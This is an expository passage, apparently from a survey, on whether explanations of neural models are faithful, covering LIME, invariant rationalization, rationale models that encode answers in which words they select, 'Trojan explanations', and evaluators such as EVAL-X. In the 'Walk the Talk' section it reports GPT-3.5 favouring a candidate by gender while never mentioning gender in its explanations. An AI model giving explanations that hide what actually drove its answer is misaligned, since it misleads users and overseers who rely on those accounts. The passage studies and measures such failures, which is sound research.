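LIME, ContextCite and SOCRAT all estimate the influence of words or sentences by fitting a weighted sum to the results of many variations. If the four cases in the table are equally common, each word's weight in an ordinary weighted sum is its average effect. The weights are zero under the "exactly one" rule and 0.5 under the other two, so they do not show whether the classifier needs both words or only one. SOCRAT's regression works with probabilities, but it has no term for combinations either. With enough balanced variations, it would also estimate no influence for either word under the "exactly one" rule.

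*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) derives the weights LIME converges to as the number of altered copies of a text grows. It finds that when a simple rule depends on the presence of certain words, LIME gives those words large weights and all others weights near zero. This is reassuring for rules like "both" and "at least one". But the paper's formula implies that the weights under the "exactly one" rule are close to zero, at least for long texts when LIME gives all the altered copies equal influence.

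Adding a term for each pair of words would solve the problem in this example. But a sentence with 20 different words has 190 pairs, so the method would need many more variations, and the explanation would be much harder to read.

The weights also depend on how the method chooses its variations. Under the "exactly one" rule, if "bad" remains in 80% of the variations, the average effect of "not" is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If "bad" remains in only 20%, the effect is +0.6, even though the classifier is the same. Mardaoui and Garreau observed such a change of sign in practice. In one review, LIME gave the word "came" a negative weight when copies with few deletions counted much more than the others, and a positive weight when the difference was smaller. They know of no principled way to choose how much more these copies should count.

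Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues measured the error that comes from assuming that effects add up. They trained networks to compute randomly generated logical formulas perfectly, so they could calculate the true responsibility of every input and compare it with the scores from several explanation methods. One method used Shapley values, which average how much the output changes when a feature is added to different subsets of the others. For formulas with ten variables and only "and" and "or", its scores diverged from the true responsibilities by 0.175, where 0 is a perfect match. When the formulas could also contain "not" and "exactly one of", the divergence rose to 0.269. The researchers' own method, which tests combinations of inputs, diverged much less, by 0.046 and 0.072. But they designed it to estimate responsibility, so this measure favours it.

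### What the variations leave out

SOCRAT varies whole sentences and infers each word's effect from many such variations. This inference fails when two words always stay or disappear together. Suppose every variation keeps either both words of "Supreme Court" or neither, and only "Court" affects the translation. The data then determine the combined influence of the two words but not how to divide it. SOCRAT's regression starts from the same positive influence for every input word, so it divides the combined influence equally, even though "Supreme" has none.

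Ridge regression, which LIME uses, behaves the same way, and it also treats all weights alike before seeing the data. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* describes how it gives each of k identical predictors 1/k of the weight that one would get alone. SOCRAT's uncertainty intervals would stay wide for both words, which is a useful warning. The problem also affects SOCRAT's groups less than it would affect individual scores, because two words with equal links to the same output tend to end up in one group. The group "Supreme Court" is then correct as a joint cause, even though one of its words had no effect.

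Because SOCRAT's regression ignores word order, it also has to make the same prediction for "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", which a competent translator would translate differently. Similarly, LIME's standard version for text deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so if "good" appears ten times in a review, the word's weight cannot show which occurrence mattered.

Some variations are also out-of-distribution inputs, such as the nonsense sentences that SOCRAT's autoencoder produces at its more extreme settings. A translator's response to one of them is a real effect of the intervention, but it may reveal little about how it translates ordinary sentences.

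Vafa and colleagues generated strings of 17 random zeros and ones, each followed by an equals sign and whichever digit was more common. They trained one model on complete strings and another on strings with random parts missing. The two models did equally well on complete strings. When given only a few of the digits, the model trained on complete strings should have become less certain of its answer, but it didn't. Deleting digits to explain the models' answers would therefore give different explanations for the two models.

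### Inputs that depend on each other

Most methods change one input and leave the rest alone. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) notes that black-box explanation tools generally assume no input causes another. That assumption is reasonable for the made-up classifier but not for a loan application, where high expenses can cause a negative cash flow. If a program changes the cash flow and leaves the expenses as they were, the result will correctly describe the model but may hide the fact that the expenses made the cash flow negative.

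Strobel and colleagues therefore combine the neural network with a causal model of its inputs. When they change the expenses, the cash flow changes too, unless they hold it fixed. In a case study of the US food assistance programme SNAP, ignoring these dependencies more than doubled the median number of causes their method reported, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious. This percentage depends on the causal model, which the method takes as given. An error in that model could create spurious causes or hide real ones.

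They also found that 68.7% of the cases in their experiments had more than one minimal cause. An explanation that gives only one can be correct and still mislead, because a reader may assume that removing this cause would always change the outcome.

We face the same choice with text. If we make the subject of a sentence plural, we can change the verb to match or leave it alone. Changing both keeps the sentence grammatical but tests two words together, while changing only the subject isolates one word but gives the model a sentence it would rarely encounter.

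### Inside the model

Tests that change only the input don't show the steps between the words and the output. Two classifiers could follow the "exactly one" rule by different calculations. One checks whether at least one of "not" and "bad" is present and whether both are, then subtracts the second result from the first. The other checks for "not" without "bad" and for "bad" without "not", then adds the results. They give the same output for every input, so no change to the input can distinguish them.

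A researcher who can change internal values can distinguish the two classifiers. Given a review with both words, the first classifier computes 1 − 1 = 0. If the researcher forces its internal value for "both" to 0, the output becomes 1. The other classifier has no such value to change. Such interventions can therefore test claims about how a model reaches its output, while input tests show only which inputs matter.

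They can also separate information that a network contains from information that it uses. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) cites a technique called causal mediation analysis for this purpose. For example, a translation network's internal values might indicate whether a sentence is about a man or a woman without affecting the translation. To test for an effect, researchers can replace those values with ones from a sentence about a person of the other gender and see whether the translation changes.

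These tests are not possible with a black box, and their results can be hard to interpret. Tull and colleagues point out that an individual neuron usually has no known meaning, so learning how it affects the output does little to help people understand the model. They also doubt the common belief that a successful network must have learned meaningful intermediate variables. Concept models partly avoid this problem because their internal values have names. Sun and colleagues, for example, changed thousands of predictions by switching off "overpriced", a value that people could at least describe, although leakage can make such a name inaccurate.

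### Looking for the cause of the label

In a rationale model, the selector keeps whatever predicts the label in the training data, even if it has nothing to do with why the label is correct. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which Jaakkola co-wrote, gives the example of a beer review with separate sentences about smell, palate and overall quality. All three sentences may predict the smell rating, but only the first is about smell.

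They constructed a small example with three sentences, one about smell, one about palate and one giving an overall verdict. Each sentence is either favourable or unfavourable, and all three predict the rating equally well. The smell sentence influences the rating, the rating influences the overall verdict, and the palate sentence is correlated with the other two sentences. No amount of data of this kind would provide a basis for a selector to choose the smell sentence over the others.

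Their solution is to compare *environments*, which are parts of the data where the inputs have different distributions. Different brands of beer could serve as environments, since some are better known for their looks and others for their taste. In a second environment of the constructed example, favourable smell sentences are slightly more common, at 60% instead of 50%. The table shows the probability of a good smell rating when each sentence is favourable:

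| Favourable sentence | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Overall | 0.900 | 0.926 |
| Palate | 0.900 | 0.912 |

Only the smell sentence has the same relationship to the rating in both environments. Chang and colleagues call this property *invariance* and train three networks to find rationales that have it. A selector chooses the rationale, and two predictors use it to predict the label. One predictor also receives the name of the environment.

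If the rationale is the overall verdict, the name helps, because the predictor can use 0.926 in one environment and 0.900 in the other. If the rationale is the smell sentence, the name adds nothing. The selector therefore minimises

L₁ + λ × h(L₁ − L₂),

where L₁ is the error of the predictor without the name, L₂ is the error of the predictor with it, and h is a function that grows with the gap between them. The selector has to find words that predict the label well and make the name of the environment useless.

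To test the method, Chang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to the start of each sentence in a set of film reviews. The mark was correlated with the reviewer's verdict, more strongly in one half of the training data than in the other. The correlation was very different in the test data.

| Model | Added mark in the rationale | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selector and one predictor | 78.24% | 72.25% |
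| Invariant rationalization | 0% | 87.05% |

The first model's rationales may well be faithful, even though they look like failures. They show that the predictor received the punctuation, and the model's poor accuracy when the punctuation became misleading suggests that the predictor relied on it. Rationales that left it out would have hidden the model's main fault. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that rationales based on spurious correlations may still faithfully describe the model. Their method trains a different model that relies less on such correlations, rather than explaining the same model better.

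The beer reviews provide a more realistic test. Lei and colleagues had selected reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were only weakly related. Chang and colleagues did the opposite and trained on reviews in which the ratings were strongly related. They formed two environments according to how accurately the other ratings predicted the one in question. With rationales of 20 words, the table shows the percentage of selected words that agreed with human annotations:

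| Aspect | Selector and one predictor | Invariant rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13.5% | 58.0% |
| Aroma | 34.3% | 42.7% |
| Palate | 19.8% | 44.0% |

The two models' accuracies on the validation reviews differed by less than four percentage points for each aspect, so accuracy alone would have been little help in detecting that one model often selected text about the wrong aspect.

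Invariance is evidence of a cause only if the relationship between the true cause and the label stays the same in every environment and the spurious relationships change. If the added punctuation had been equally informative in both halves of the film data, the name of the environment would not have helped the second predictor, and training would not have discouraged the selector from choosing the marks. The causal interpretation of the beer example is also questionable, because a drinker's experience probably causes both the sentence about smell and the smell rating. The sentence may therefore be a reliable sign of the rating without causing it. Chang and colleagues describe invariance as an approximation to finding causal features.

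Later researchers adapted the idea to other tasks. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) uses the same three networks to reduce bias in toxic language detection. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) applies the principle to graphs, such as a house-shaped pattern attached to a tree-shaped base. Its method divides each graph into a part that determines the label and a part that does not, then intervenes on the second part to create new training distributions. This reduces the need for ready-made environments, but the method still has to learn which part determines the label.

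### Causal definitions of faithfulness

Some recent definitions of faithfulness are explicitly about interventions on the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on the philosophical view that a causal explanation includes claims about what would happen if the thing it describes were different. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to slightly altered questions.

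Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give a mathematical definition for language models that explain their answers in words. They compare two numbers for every concept in a question, such as the age or gender of a job applicant:

- The *causal effect* is the average change in the model's distribution of answers when the concept takes other values and everything else stays the same.
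- The *explanation-implied effect* is how often the model's explanations indicate that the concept influenced the answer.

Faithfulness is the correlation between the concepts' causal effects and their explanation-implied effects across the concepts in the question. In one example, GPT-3.5 preferred a woman to a man for a nursing job in 74% of trials, and still preferred the woman in 70% after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. It never mentioned gender in its explanations. Gender therefore had a large causal effect but an explanation-implied effect of zero, which lowers the correlation.

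A correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers vary together, regardless of their size. If three concepts had effects in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, a model that mentioned them in 1%, 2% and 3% of its explanations would get a perfect score even though it almost never gave its reasons. Changing one concept at a time also brings back the problem with the "at least one" rule. If a candidate has two qualifications and either is enough to win, changing one has no effect, and an explanation that correctly mentions both could score badly.

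*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) proposes testing both necessity and sufficiency. If an explanation identifies a feature or reasoning step as decisive, removing it should lower the model's confidence in proportion, and supplying it alone should roughly restore the prediction. In the made-up classifier, a single word fails the necessity test under the "at least one" rule and the sufficiency test under the "both" rule. The pair passes both tests under either rule. Testing groups of words therefore avoids rejecting a correct explanation, but someone first has to find the right group, and a 20-word sentence has more than a million possible groups.

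## How can a rationale give away the answer without explaining it?

A rationale can be sufficient for the right prediction and still explain nothing. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) give a minimal example in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. A model has to sort texts into two classes, and the full text always determines the class. The selector passes on only the first word if the text belongs to one class, and only the last word if it belongs to the other. The predictor can then always identify the class by checking which end of the text the word came from.

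Suppose a model selects the last word of a review as its rationale when the rating is good and the first word when it is bad. The rationale for the favourable review "Pours with lovely amber colour" is then "colour", and the rationale for a complaint that begins with the same word is "Pours". Both rationales are as short as possible and lead to the correct prediction, but neither explains why the beer got its rating. Yu and colleagues call this failure *degeneration*. Later papers mostly call it *encoding*, because the answer is in the choice of words and not in their meaning.

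### Why joint training allows it

The selector processes the whole text, so it can determine the class and encode it in the positions it selects. The predictor can then infer the class from those positions, even if the selected words have nothing to do with the label. The training loss allows this because it depends only on prediction accuracy and the length of the selection.

The total penalty can even be lower for an uninformative word. With the values from the earlier example (0.0003 per word and 0.0006 per switch), the penalty is 0.0015 for selecting "lovely amber colour" and also for selecting "lovely" alone, which has an unselected word on each side. Selecting only the first or last word of the text has a penalty of 0.0009, because that word has one neighbour. If all these selections lead to the same prediction, the single word at the edge has the lowest penalty.

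The predictor can often detect where a word came from because the model does not close the gaps left by unselected words. Dai and Goebel, for example, replace each unselected word with a vector of zeros, which leaves the pattern of selection visible. Closing the gaps would not solve the problem, since the two networks could still use a full stop to signal one class and a comma to signal the other. Liu and colleagues reprint a favourable beer review from which an ordinary rationale model selected only a full stop, though they say they picked this example for effect.

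Yu and colleagues tested the 2016 design for this problem by training it on the parts of beer reviews that discuss appearance. One favourable review praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam that clings to the glass), but the model selected "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the researchers suspect that the selector had assigned one group of colour words to each verdict. The example suggests this but doesn't prove it, since some drinkers may prefer dark beers.

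A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues built a selector that first predicts the class from the full text, then uses both the text and its prediction to choose words. This makes it easier for the selector to learn a code. They limited the rationales to about eight words and trained a separate network to predict the class from the words left out. A good rationale should leave little evidence in those words, so this network's accuracy should be low.

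| Selection | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector that predicts the class first | 87.0% | 85.8% |

A classifier given the whole text reached 87.1% accuracy. The rationales in the last row gave almost the same accuracy, yet removing them from the review took away less evidence than removing random words. Yu and colleagues use a third network to prevent this and consider it essential for a selector of this kind.

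They also suggest why the original experiments looked better. Lei and colleagues predicted a rating on a continuous scale, which gives the selector more detailed feedback than a yes-or-no label. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the model for continuous ratings, 90.1% of the selected words matched human annotations, compared with 86.1% for the yes-or-no version.

### What the best solution looks like

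Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that, under certain conditions, encoding gives the lowest loss in joint training. They were addressing L2X and INVASE, which train a selector and a predictor together and work on images and tables as well as text.

Their first result is that the best solution selects at most one feature (a pixel, a word or a column of a table) for each input. This holds when the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with every selected feature. The selector can classify the input itself and use a different feature to stand for each class. It then selects only the feature that stands for the answer, and the predictor learns which feature stands for which class. The predictions are already perfect, so selecting more features would only add to the penalty.

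In such a code, the choice of a single pixel or word can convey more than enough information to identify the answer. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Choosing one pixel from an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels can convey log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while naming one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Similarly, choosing one word from a 145-word review can convey about 7.2 bits, while giving a rating from one to five stars takes about 2.3 bits.

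Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to inputs that leave some doubt about the class. A selector that may choose up to two of 784 pixels has 307,721 possible selections. Each selection can stand for a different set of probabilities, such as a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of a 1, so the predictor can reproduce those probabilities from which pixels were selected, without using their values.

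Their second result concerns features that matter only because they determine which other features matter. Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, a substance in the blood, indicates heart injury. If it is abnormal, images of the heart are informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can pass on the heart images in the first case and the X-ray in the second, so the predictor can infer the troponin result from the kind of image it receives.

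The proof compares a selector that picks troponin and the relevant image with one that picks only the image. Both allow equally good predictions if each branch uses a different set of features, so the penalty favours the selector that leaves troponin out. A doctor who sees only the image would not learn that the troponin blood test determined which image was relevant.

In this case the selected image is real evidence, which makes the encoding harder to notice. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a definition that covers it. An explanation encodes if the fact that certain features were selected helps to predict the label even after one knows their values:

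P(label | values, selection) ≠ P(label | values).

They illustrate this with an abstract example that fits the two kinds of image. Suppose troponin is abnormal in half of the patients, and each image is equally likely to look good or bad, independently of everything else. The relevant image matches the patient's outcome 90% of the time, and the other image is unrelated to it. If we know only that a patient's heart image looks bad, the chance of a bad outcome is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. If we also know that the selector chose the heart image, troponin must be abnormal, so the selection raises the chance by 20 percentage points, to 90%.

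An explanation that always selects the same features cannot encode anything by this definition. Puli and colleagues say that explanations without encoding have a "what you see is what you get" property.

Both results by Jethani and colleagues describe the best possible solution, which training may not find. They tested the second on three artificial datasets in which each case consists of eleven random numbers. The sign of the eleventh decides which of the others affect the label, so a correct explanation should always include it. L2X included it in 24%, 31% and 62% of cases, and INVASE in 41%, 47% and 38%. According to the theory, neither method should ever include it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the exceptions to incomplete training in INVASE and to the fixed number of features that L2X must select.

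*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) proves a more general result that does not require each branch to use different features. Suppose an ice-cream seller makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25 °C. The selector can include the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm ones. The predictor learns that a missing temperature means a warm day, so its predictions stay perfect while the average explanation gets shorter. The selector could equally hide the temperature on cold days instead, so it can omit the only relevant feature on every day of the more common kind.

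In the artificial datasets, the eleventh number is positive half of the time, so this trick can hide it in half of the cases without losing accuracy. When Ellinson and colleagues repeated the test, INVASE included the number about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of all the relevant features. Adding the eleventh number back by hand would have raised this to at least 99.8%, so almost everything INVASE missed was that number, which in theory it can hide without losing accuracy.

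### Ten digits from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on the handwritten digits of MNIST with several limits on the number of pixels it could select. They kept the smallest limit whose accuracy stayed within five percentage points of a model given the full image. With that limit, a single pixel, L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for the model given all 784 pixels.

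No pixel's value could contain that much information, because handwritten digits overlap and whether one spot is dark or light narrows down the possibilities only slightly. Puli and colleagues describe the selected pixel as a black one from the background. The selector must have recognised the digit and conveyed it through the pixel's position.

Measuring the effect takes some care, because a test has to separate what the selected pixels contain from what their selection conveys. A new network trained on L2X's selections would simply learn the same code. A network trained on complete images would not know the code, but an image with nearly everything hidden is an out-of-distribution input, so its answers would mean little. Jethani and colleagues therefore introduced an evaluator called EVAL-X, which works as follows:

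1. For each training image, a program hides every pixel with a probability of one half, regardless of what the image shows.
2. A classifier learns to predict the digit from the pixels that remain.
3. The researchers give this classifier the pixels that the method under test selected, and measure how often it is right.

The pixels hidden in training are chosen at random, so their pattern carries no information about the digit and the classifier has to learn from the values of the visible pixels. Jethani and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier trained this way would give the correct probability of each digit for any set of visible pixels.

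The next table compares each method's own predictor with EVAL-X on the same selections. BASE-X is a jointly trained model that the researchers built for comparison.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

An accuracy of 11.4% is barely better than guessing among ten digits. BASE-X often selected only a few pixels, or none, for the digits 1 and 7, so even an empty selection could serve as a signal. EVAL-X reached 86.7% with pixels chosen by REAL-X, a method whose predictor trains separately from its selector, so small selections do not always score low.

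The same gap appeared on a medical task, in which L2X had to recognise an enlarged heart from ten small patches of a chest X-ray. Its own predictor was right 75.0% of the time, but EVAL-X was right only 54.0% of the time with the same patches, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

EVAL-X has a weakness that affects the exact figures. Its training hides each pixel with a probability of one half, which leaves about 392 of the 784 visible, so in practice it never trains on an image with only one visible pixel. L2X's selections are therefore unusual inputs for EVAL-X too, and it might do better if it were trained on more of them. The artificial datasets have only eleven features, so the researchers could check EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for each possible set of features. The scores differed by at most 0.027 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That check does not extend to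 images, but an error in EVAL-X could hardly account for a drop from 96.0% to 11.4%. EVAL-X is less reliable for small differences, and Puli and colleagues show that it can rank an explanation that encodes above one that does not.

### High accuracy from meaningless selections

Liu and colleagues trained a selector on reviews of beer aroma using only the penalties for length and scattered words, so nothing in its training favored words that predict the rating. They then trained a predictor on its selections, which were about 10% of each text. The predictor classified about 95% of the training reviews correctly, nearly as many as a predictor given the full text.

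To test whether 10% of a review is often enough to reveal the verdict, the researchers gave the same selections to the predictor trained on full texts. It was right only about 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the selections contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to treat meaningless patterns as signs of a good or bad rating.

They trace this to confusing the probability of a rating given a feature in the original reviews with the same probability in the selected rationales. A full stop is equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, so it doesn't help predict the rating. Suppose the selector happens to include a full stop in 80% of the favourable rationales and 20% of the unfavourable ones. Among the rationales, a full stop now indicates a favourable review four times out of five. If the predictor learns this correlation,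 strengthening it lowers the selector's loss, so training can turn an accidental pattern into a code for the rating. Invariant rationalization addresses a different problem, spurious correlations that are already in the data.

The experiment shows that a predictor's accuracy on its training data is no evidence that the rationales are meaningful, but it does not show that the two networks had developed a working code. The selector never received any feedback about the label, and the first predictor did much worse on new reviews. That predictor may have memorised its training reviews, because about 14 words are often enough to identify one review among roughly 30,000. By contrast, L2X's single-pixel code worked on images that neither network had trained on.

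The 58% figure is also uncertain, because a predictor trained only on complete reviews may miss some of the sentiment in fragments. Jethani and colleagues trained EVAL-X on incomplete inputs because of this same out-of-distribution problem.

To look for such patterns in ordinary rationale models, Liu and colleagues trained another network, the attacker, to select words from a review that would make the predictor give the opposite verdict. This should be difficult if the predictor relies on real praise, because an unfavourable review contains little of it, but easy if the predictor relies on full stops. The attacks succeeded at a high rate on all three beer datasets. Some may have succeeded only because many reviews mix praise and criticism, but the success rate fell to about 50% after the researchers retrained the predictor to ignore the attacker's selections.

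### Can an unselected word affect the prediction?

Liu and colleagues' "certification of exclusion" covers only the predictor. Dai and Goebel write that replacing unselected features with zeros guarantees that the final prediction uses only the selected ones, but that guarantee holds only while the selection stays fixed.

When someone submits an altered text, the selector runs again and may choose different words, which can lead to a different answer.

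Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine such a case with a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, more so than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed". Suppose also that the selector was trained to imitate human highlights, and that people avoid giving a country as their reason. The selector could classify the review as negative because of "Iran", then pass "disappointed" to the predictor, which would classify the review the same way.

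Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction, so "Iran" is a cause of it under the but-for test, even though the word is not in the rationale and the predictor never received it. A reader would conclude that the model had misunderstood a mild complaint, when its prediction actually depended on the name of a country.

This kind of encoding is harder to recognise than a lone full stop because "disappointed" looks like a sensible reason. Puli and colleagues give another example with two types of review, such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great" and "The movie was terrible, but the day was not great". A selector could find the criticism of the film in the first review and then select "terrible", which describes the reviewer's day, because that word is a stronger sign of a bad review. Comparing rationales with what people find convincing would not reliably catch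 either case.

How much unselected words can influence the answer in this way depends on what the selector learned. The design alone limits this influence only to the amount of information the selection can carry.

### Faithful by definition, but misleading

Researchers commonly accept a rationale as faithful if the selected words were provably the predictor's only input. The first-word, last-word model and the model that reacts to "Iran" both meet that definition. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the definition is incomplete. They call a rationale a *Trojan explanation* if it carries information in a way its readers would not expect. The pattern of selection may contain the answer, or arbitrary marks such as commas may stand for a class. The selector may also signal a class by leaving out anything that would suggest another.

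To test whether this is possible in real models, they trained a network to predict a rationale model's decisions from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without any of the words. The table shows how often the network was right. FRESH trains its selector and predictor separately. A dash means that the researchers report no result.

| Dataset | Guessing | 2016 design | HardKuma | FRESH |
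|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Medical evidence (Evidence Inference) | 33.3% | 33.5% | – | 38.9% |

In most cases, the positions alone reveal something about the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg stress that this does not prove that the predictor uses the information. The pattern could also have a harmless cause. If critics tend to put their complaints at the end of a review, for instance, a selector that picks out real complaints will tend to choose words near the end, and those positions will hint at a negative decision. In a second test, the researchers counted punctuation marks, capital letters and words. For news topics, these counts predicted the decisions of the 2016 design 46.8% of the time when taken from the rationales,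 compared with 41.4% when taken from the full texts, so the selection had made these superficial features more informative.

Jacovi and Goldberg think the underlying problem is that the model may follow a different sequence of steps from the one its design suggests, which is to select a rationale and then predict from it. If the selector reaches a decision of its own, the model actually predicts, selects and predicts again, and the rationale comes after the decision that matters. They compare two imaginary models that both classify a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights a range of good and bad points. If a user claims that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision, the first rationale cannot show whether the user is right, because the selector must have assessed the review before it chose "nice".

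They propose to solve this by adding a condition to the definition of faithfulness. An explanation should describe the causal steps that led to the decision, and those steps should also match what readers will assume about them. They call this *aligned faithfulness*. They do not require rationales to be plausible, because a model that learns to produce convincing rationales will also produce them for its mistakes, as in the "Iran" example, and they regard this as an ethical problem.

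Some readers may take the highlight as a summary, chosen before any decision and containing everything the decision needed, while others may take it as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision already made. A jointly trained selector and predictor do not guarantee that either interpretation is correct. The selector may already have made the decision, so the highlight may not be a neutral summary, and the design does not ensure that the highlighted words support the decision through their meaning. A selector without access to the task could in principle produce real summaries, but Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no such model.

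Their alternative makes the order of steps explicit. The predictor first decides from the full text. The selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same decision on their own, and the program checks that they do. The selector can no longer influence the decision, so it cannot pass on a hidden one. The selected words are guaranteed only to be enough to support the decision. They may leave out other things the predictor used, and they may look odd. When Feng and colleagues reduced a question to the word "did", their network kept its answer, so "did" would pass the check.

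With this remedy, the model is no longer self-explaining in the strict sense, because its prediction no longer passes through the explanation. The new definition also makes faithfulness depend partly on the reader. The same highlight could be aligned for someone who takes it as evidence and misleading for someone who takes it as a summary, so a developer would have to find out what users assume or tell them what the highlight means. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this dependence and acknowledge that no list of Trojan explanations could be complete.

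## Which changes in training keep rationales honest?

Unlike Jacovi and Goldberg, most researchers keep the self-explaining design and change how they train the networks. A code works only if the selector produces it and the predictor learns to decode it, so changing the training of either network might prevent it.

### An opponent for the selector

The third network in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* works against the selector. This opponent receives the words left out of the rationale and learns to predict the label from them. The selector then pays a penalty unless the opponent does clearly worse than the predictor:

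penalty = max(predictor's loss − opponent's loss + h, 0).

The researchers choose the margin h. If h is 0.5, the predictor's loss is 0.2 and the opponent's loss is 0.3, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the selector then moves "huge tan head" into the rationale and the opponent's loss rises to 0.7, the penalty falls to zero. In the first-word, last-word code, all the evidence stays outside the rationale, so the opponent can do as well as the predictor and the penalty equals the full margin.

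Yu and colleagues combined the opponent with their label-aware selector, which predicts the class from the full text before choosing words. The table shows their results on reviews that cover every aspect of a beer, with 10% of the words selected. A classifier given the full text was right 87.59% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision against human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.05% | 86.14% |
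| 2016 design with opponent | 83.45% | 86.54% |
| Label-aware selector | 87.10% | 68.37% |
| Label-aware selector with opponent | 86.16% | 85.67% |

Adding the opponent raised precision by 17 points, but this mostly made up for the precision that the label-aware selector had lost. The final precision is slightly below that of the 2016 design, while accuracy is four points higher. The opponent also made rationales more complete. With 20% of the words selected, the rationales included 85.16% of the words that humans had highlighted, compared with 79.98% for the 2016 design.

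One unfavourable review called a beer cloudy and "pretty gross", with no head and no lacing. The label-aware selector chose a full stop, "looks" and two occurrences of "no" when trained alone, but chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" when trained with the opponent.

On the reviews that discuss only appearance, training with the opponent lowered the accuracy of predictions based on the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6%. This is still far above the 50% expected from guessing and barely below the 2016 design's 74.6%. Eight selected words may not be enough to hold all the evidence when a reviewer repeats a complaint.

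The penalty also applies to any word that helps predict the label, relevant or not. In one task, the model had to identify how two nouns in a sentence were related. When the nouns were "software" and "company" in a sentence about working to pay off college loans, its rationale included "loans". Yu and colleagues suspect that such words correlate with the labels in the dataset.

### Can a code survive the opponent?

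Yu and colleagues prove that a selection minimises the selector's loss if it is sufficient, comprehensive by the margin h, short and made up of few pieces. They do this by showing that each property minimises a corresponding term of the loss. They assume that both predicting networks can extract all the information in their inputs. They don't show that every dataset allows such a selection, or that training will find one.

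The theorem also concerns what information the rationale contains, not which part of it the predictor uses. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that exploits this gap. A hidden classifier first classifies the full text. The selector then passes on the first word if the result is positive and the first two words if it is negative. An opponent would easily find the evidence left outside the rationale. But the selector could add all the real evidence to the rationale, and the predictor could still use only the opening words. The extra evidence would help disguise the code by making the rationale look more reasonable.

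This code might not survive, because the method replaces selected words with zeros in the opponent's input, so the opponent could detect whether one or two words were missing from the start. A code based on the identity of a word would be harder to detect. Suppose the selector adds one unimportant word to every rationale, and the word begins with a letter from A to M for a good review and from N to Z for a bad one. The opponent would receive a gap in place of the word. The theorem therefore allows a rationale that contains all the evidence while the predictor uses none of it. Such a code seems less likely to develop, since it adds little to the evidence the predictor already has.

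Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a prediction only if people understand how the selector chose it. They tested this on sentences from film reviews by replacing single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that the same rationale was adequate before and after in all 91. When the model's prediction did not change, the HardKuma selector still changed its rationale in 33.5% of cases, and the sampled selector in 22.6%. For HardKuma, more than 70% of the changes involved words other than the replaced one.

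Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, while guessing would give about 40. The study did not include a model with an opponent, but an opponent does not make the selector itself easier to understand.

### A predictor that trains on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues prevent the predictor from learning the code. Their method, REAL-X, repeats two steps:

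1. The predictor learns to predict the label from random subsets of the features, as the independent evaluator EVAL-X does.
2. The selector chooses features and learns from how well the predictor does with them, minus a penalty for each feature chosen. The predictor does not learn from these choices.

If the selector used a background pixel to signal a 7, the predictor would treat it as an ordinary background pixel. The signal would not improve the prediction, so training would not reward the selector for using it.

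On handwritten digits, REAL-X was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image. EVAL-X reached 86.7% with the pixels REAL-X selected. The remaining seven-point gap between REAL-X and EVAL-X suggests that the selector may have found groups of pixels that suit the quirks of its own predictor.

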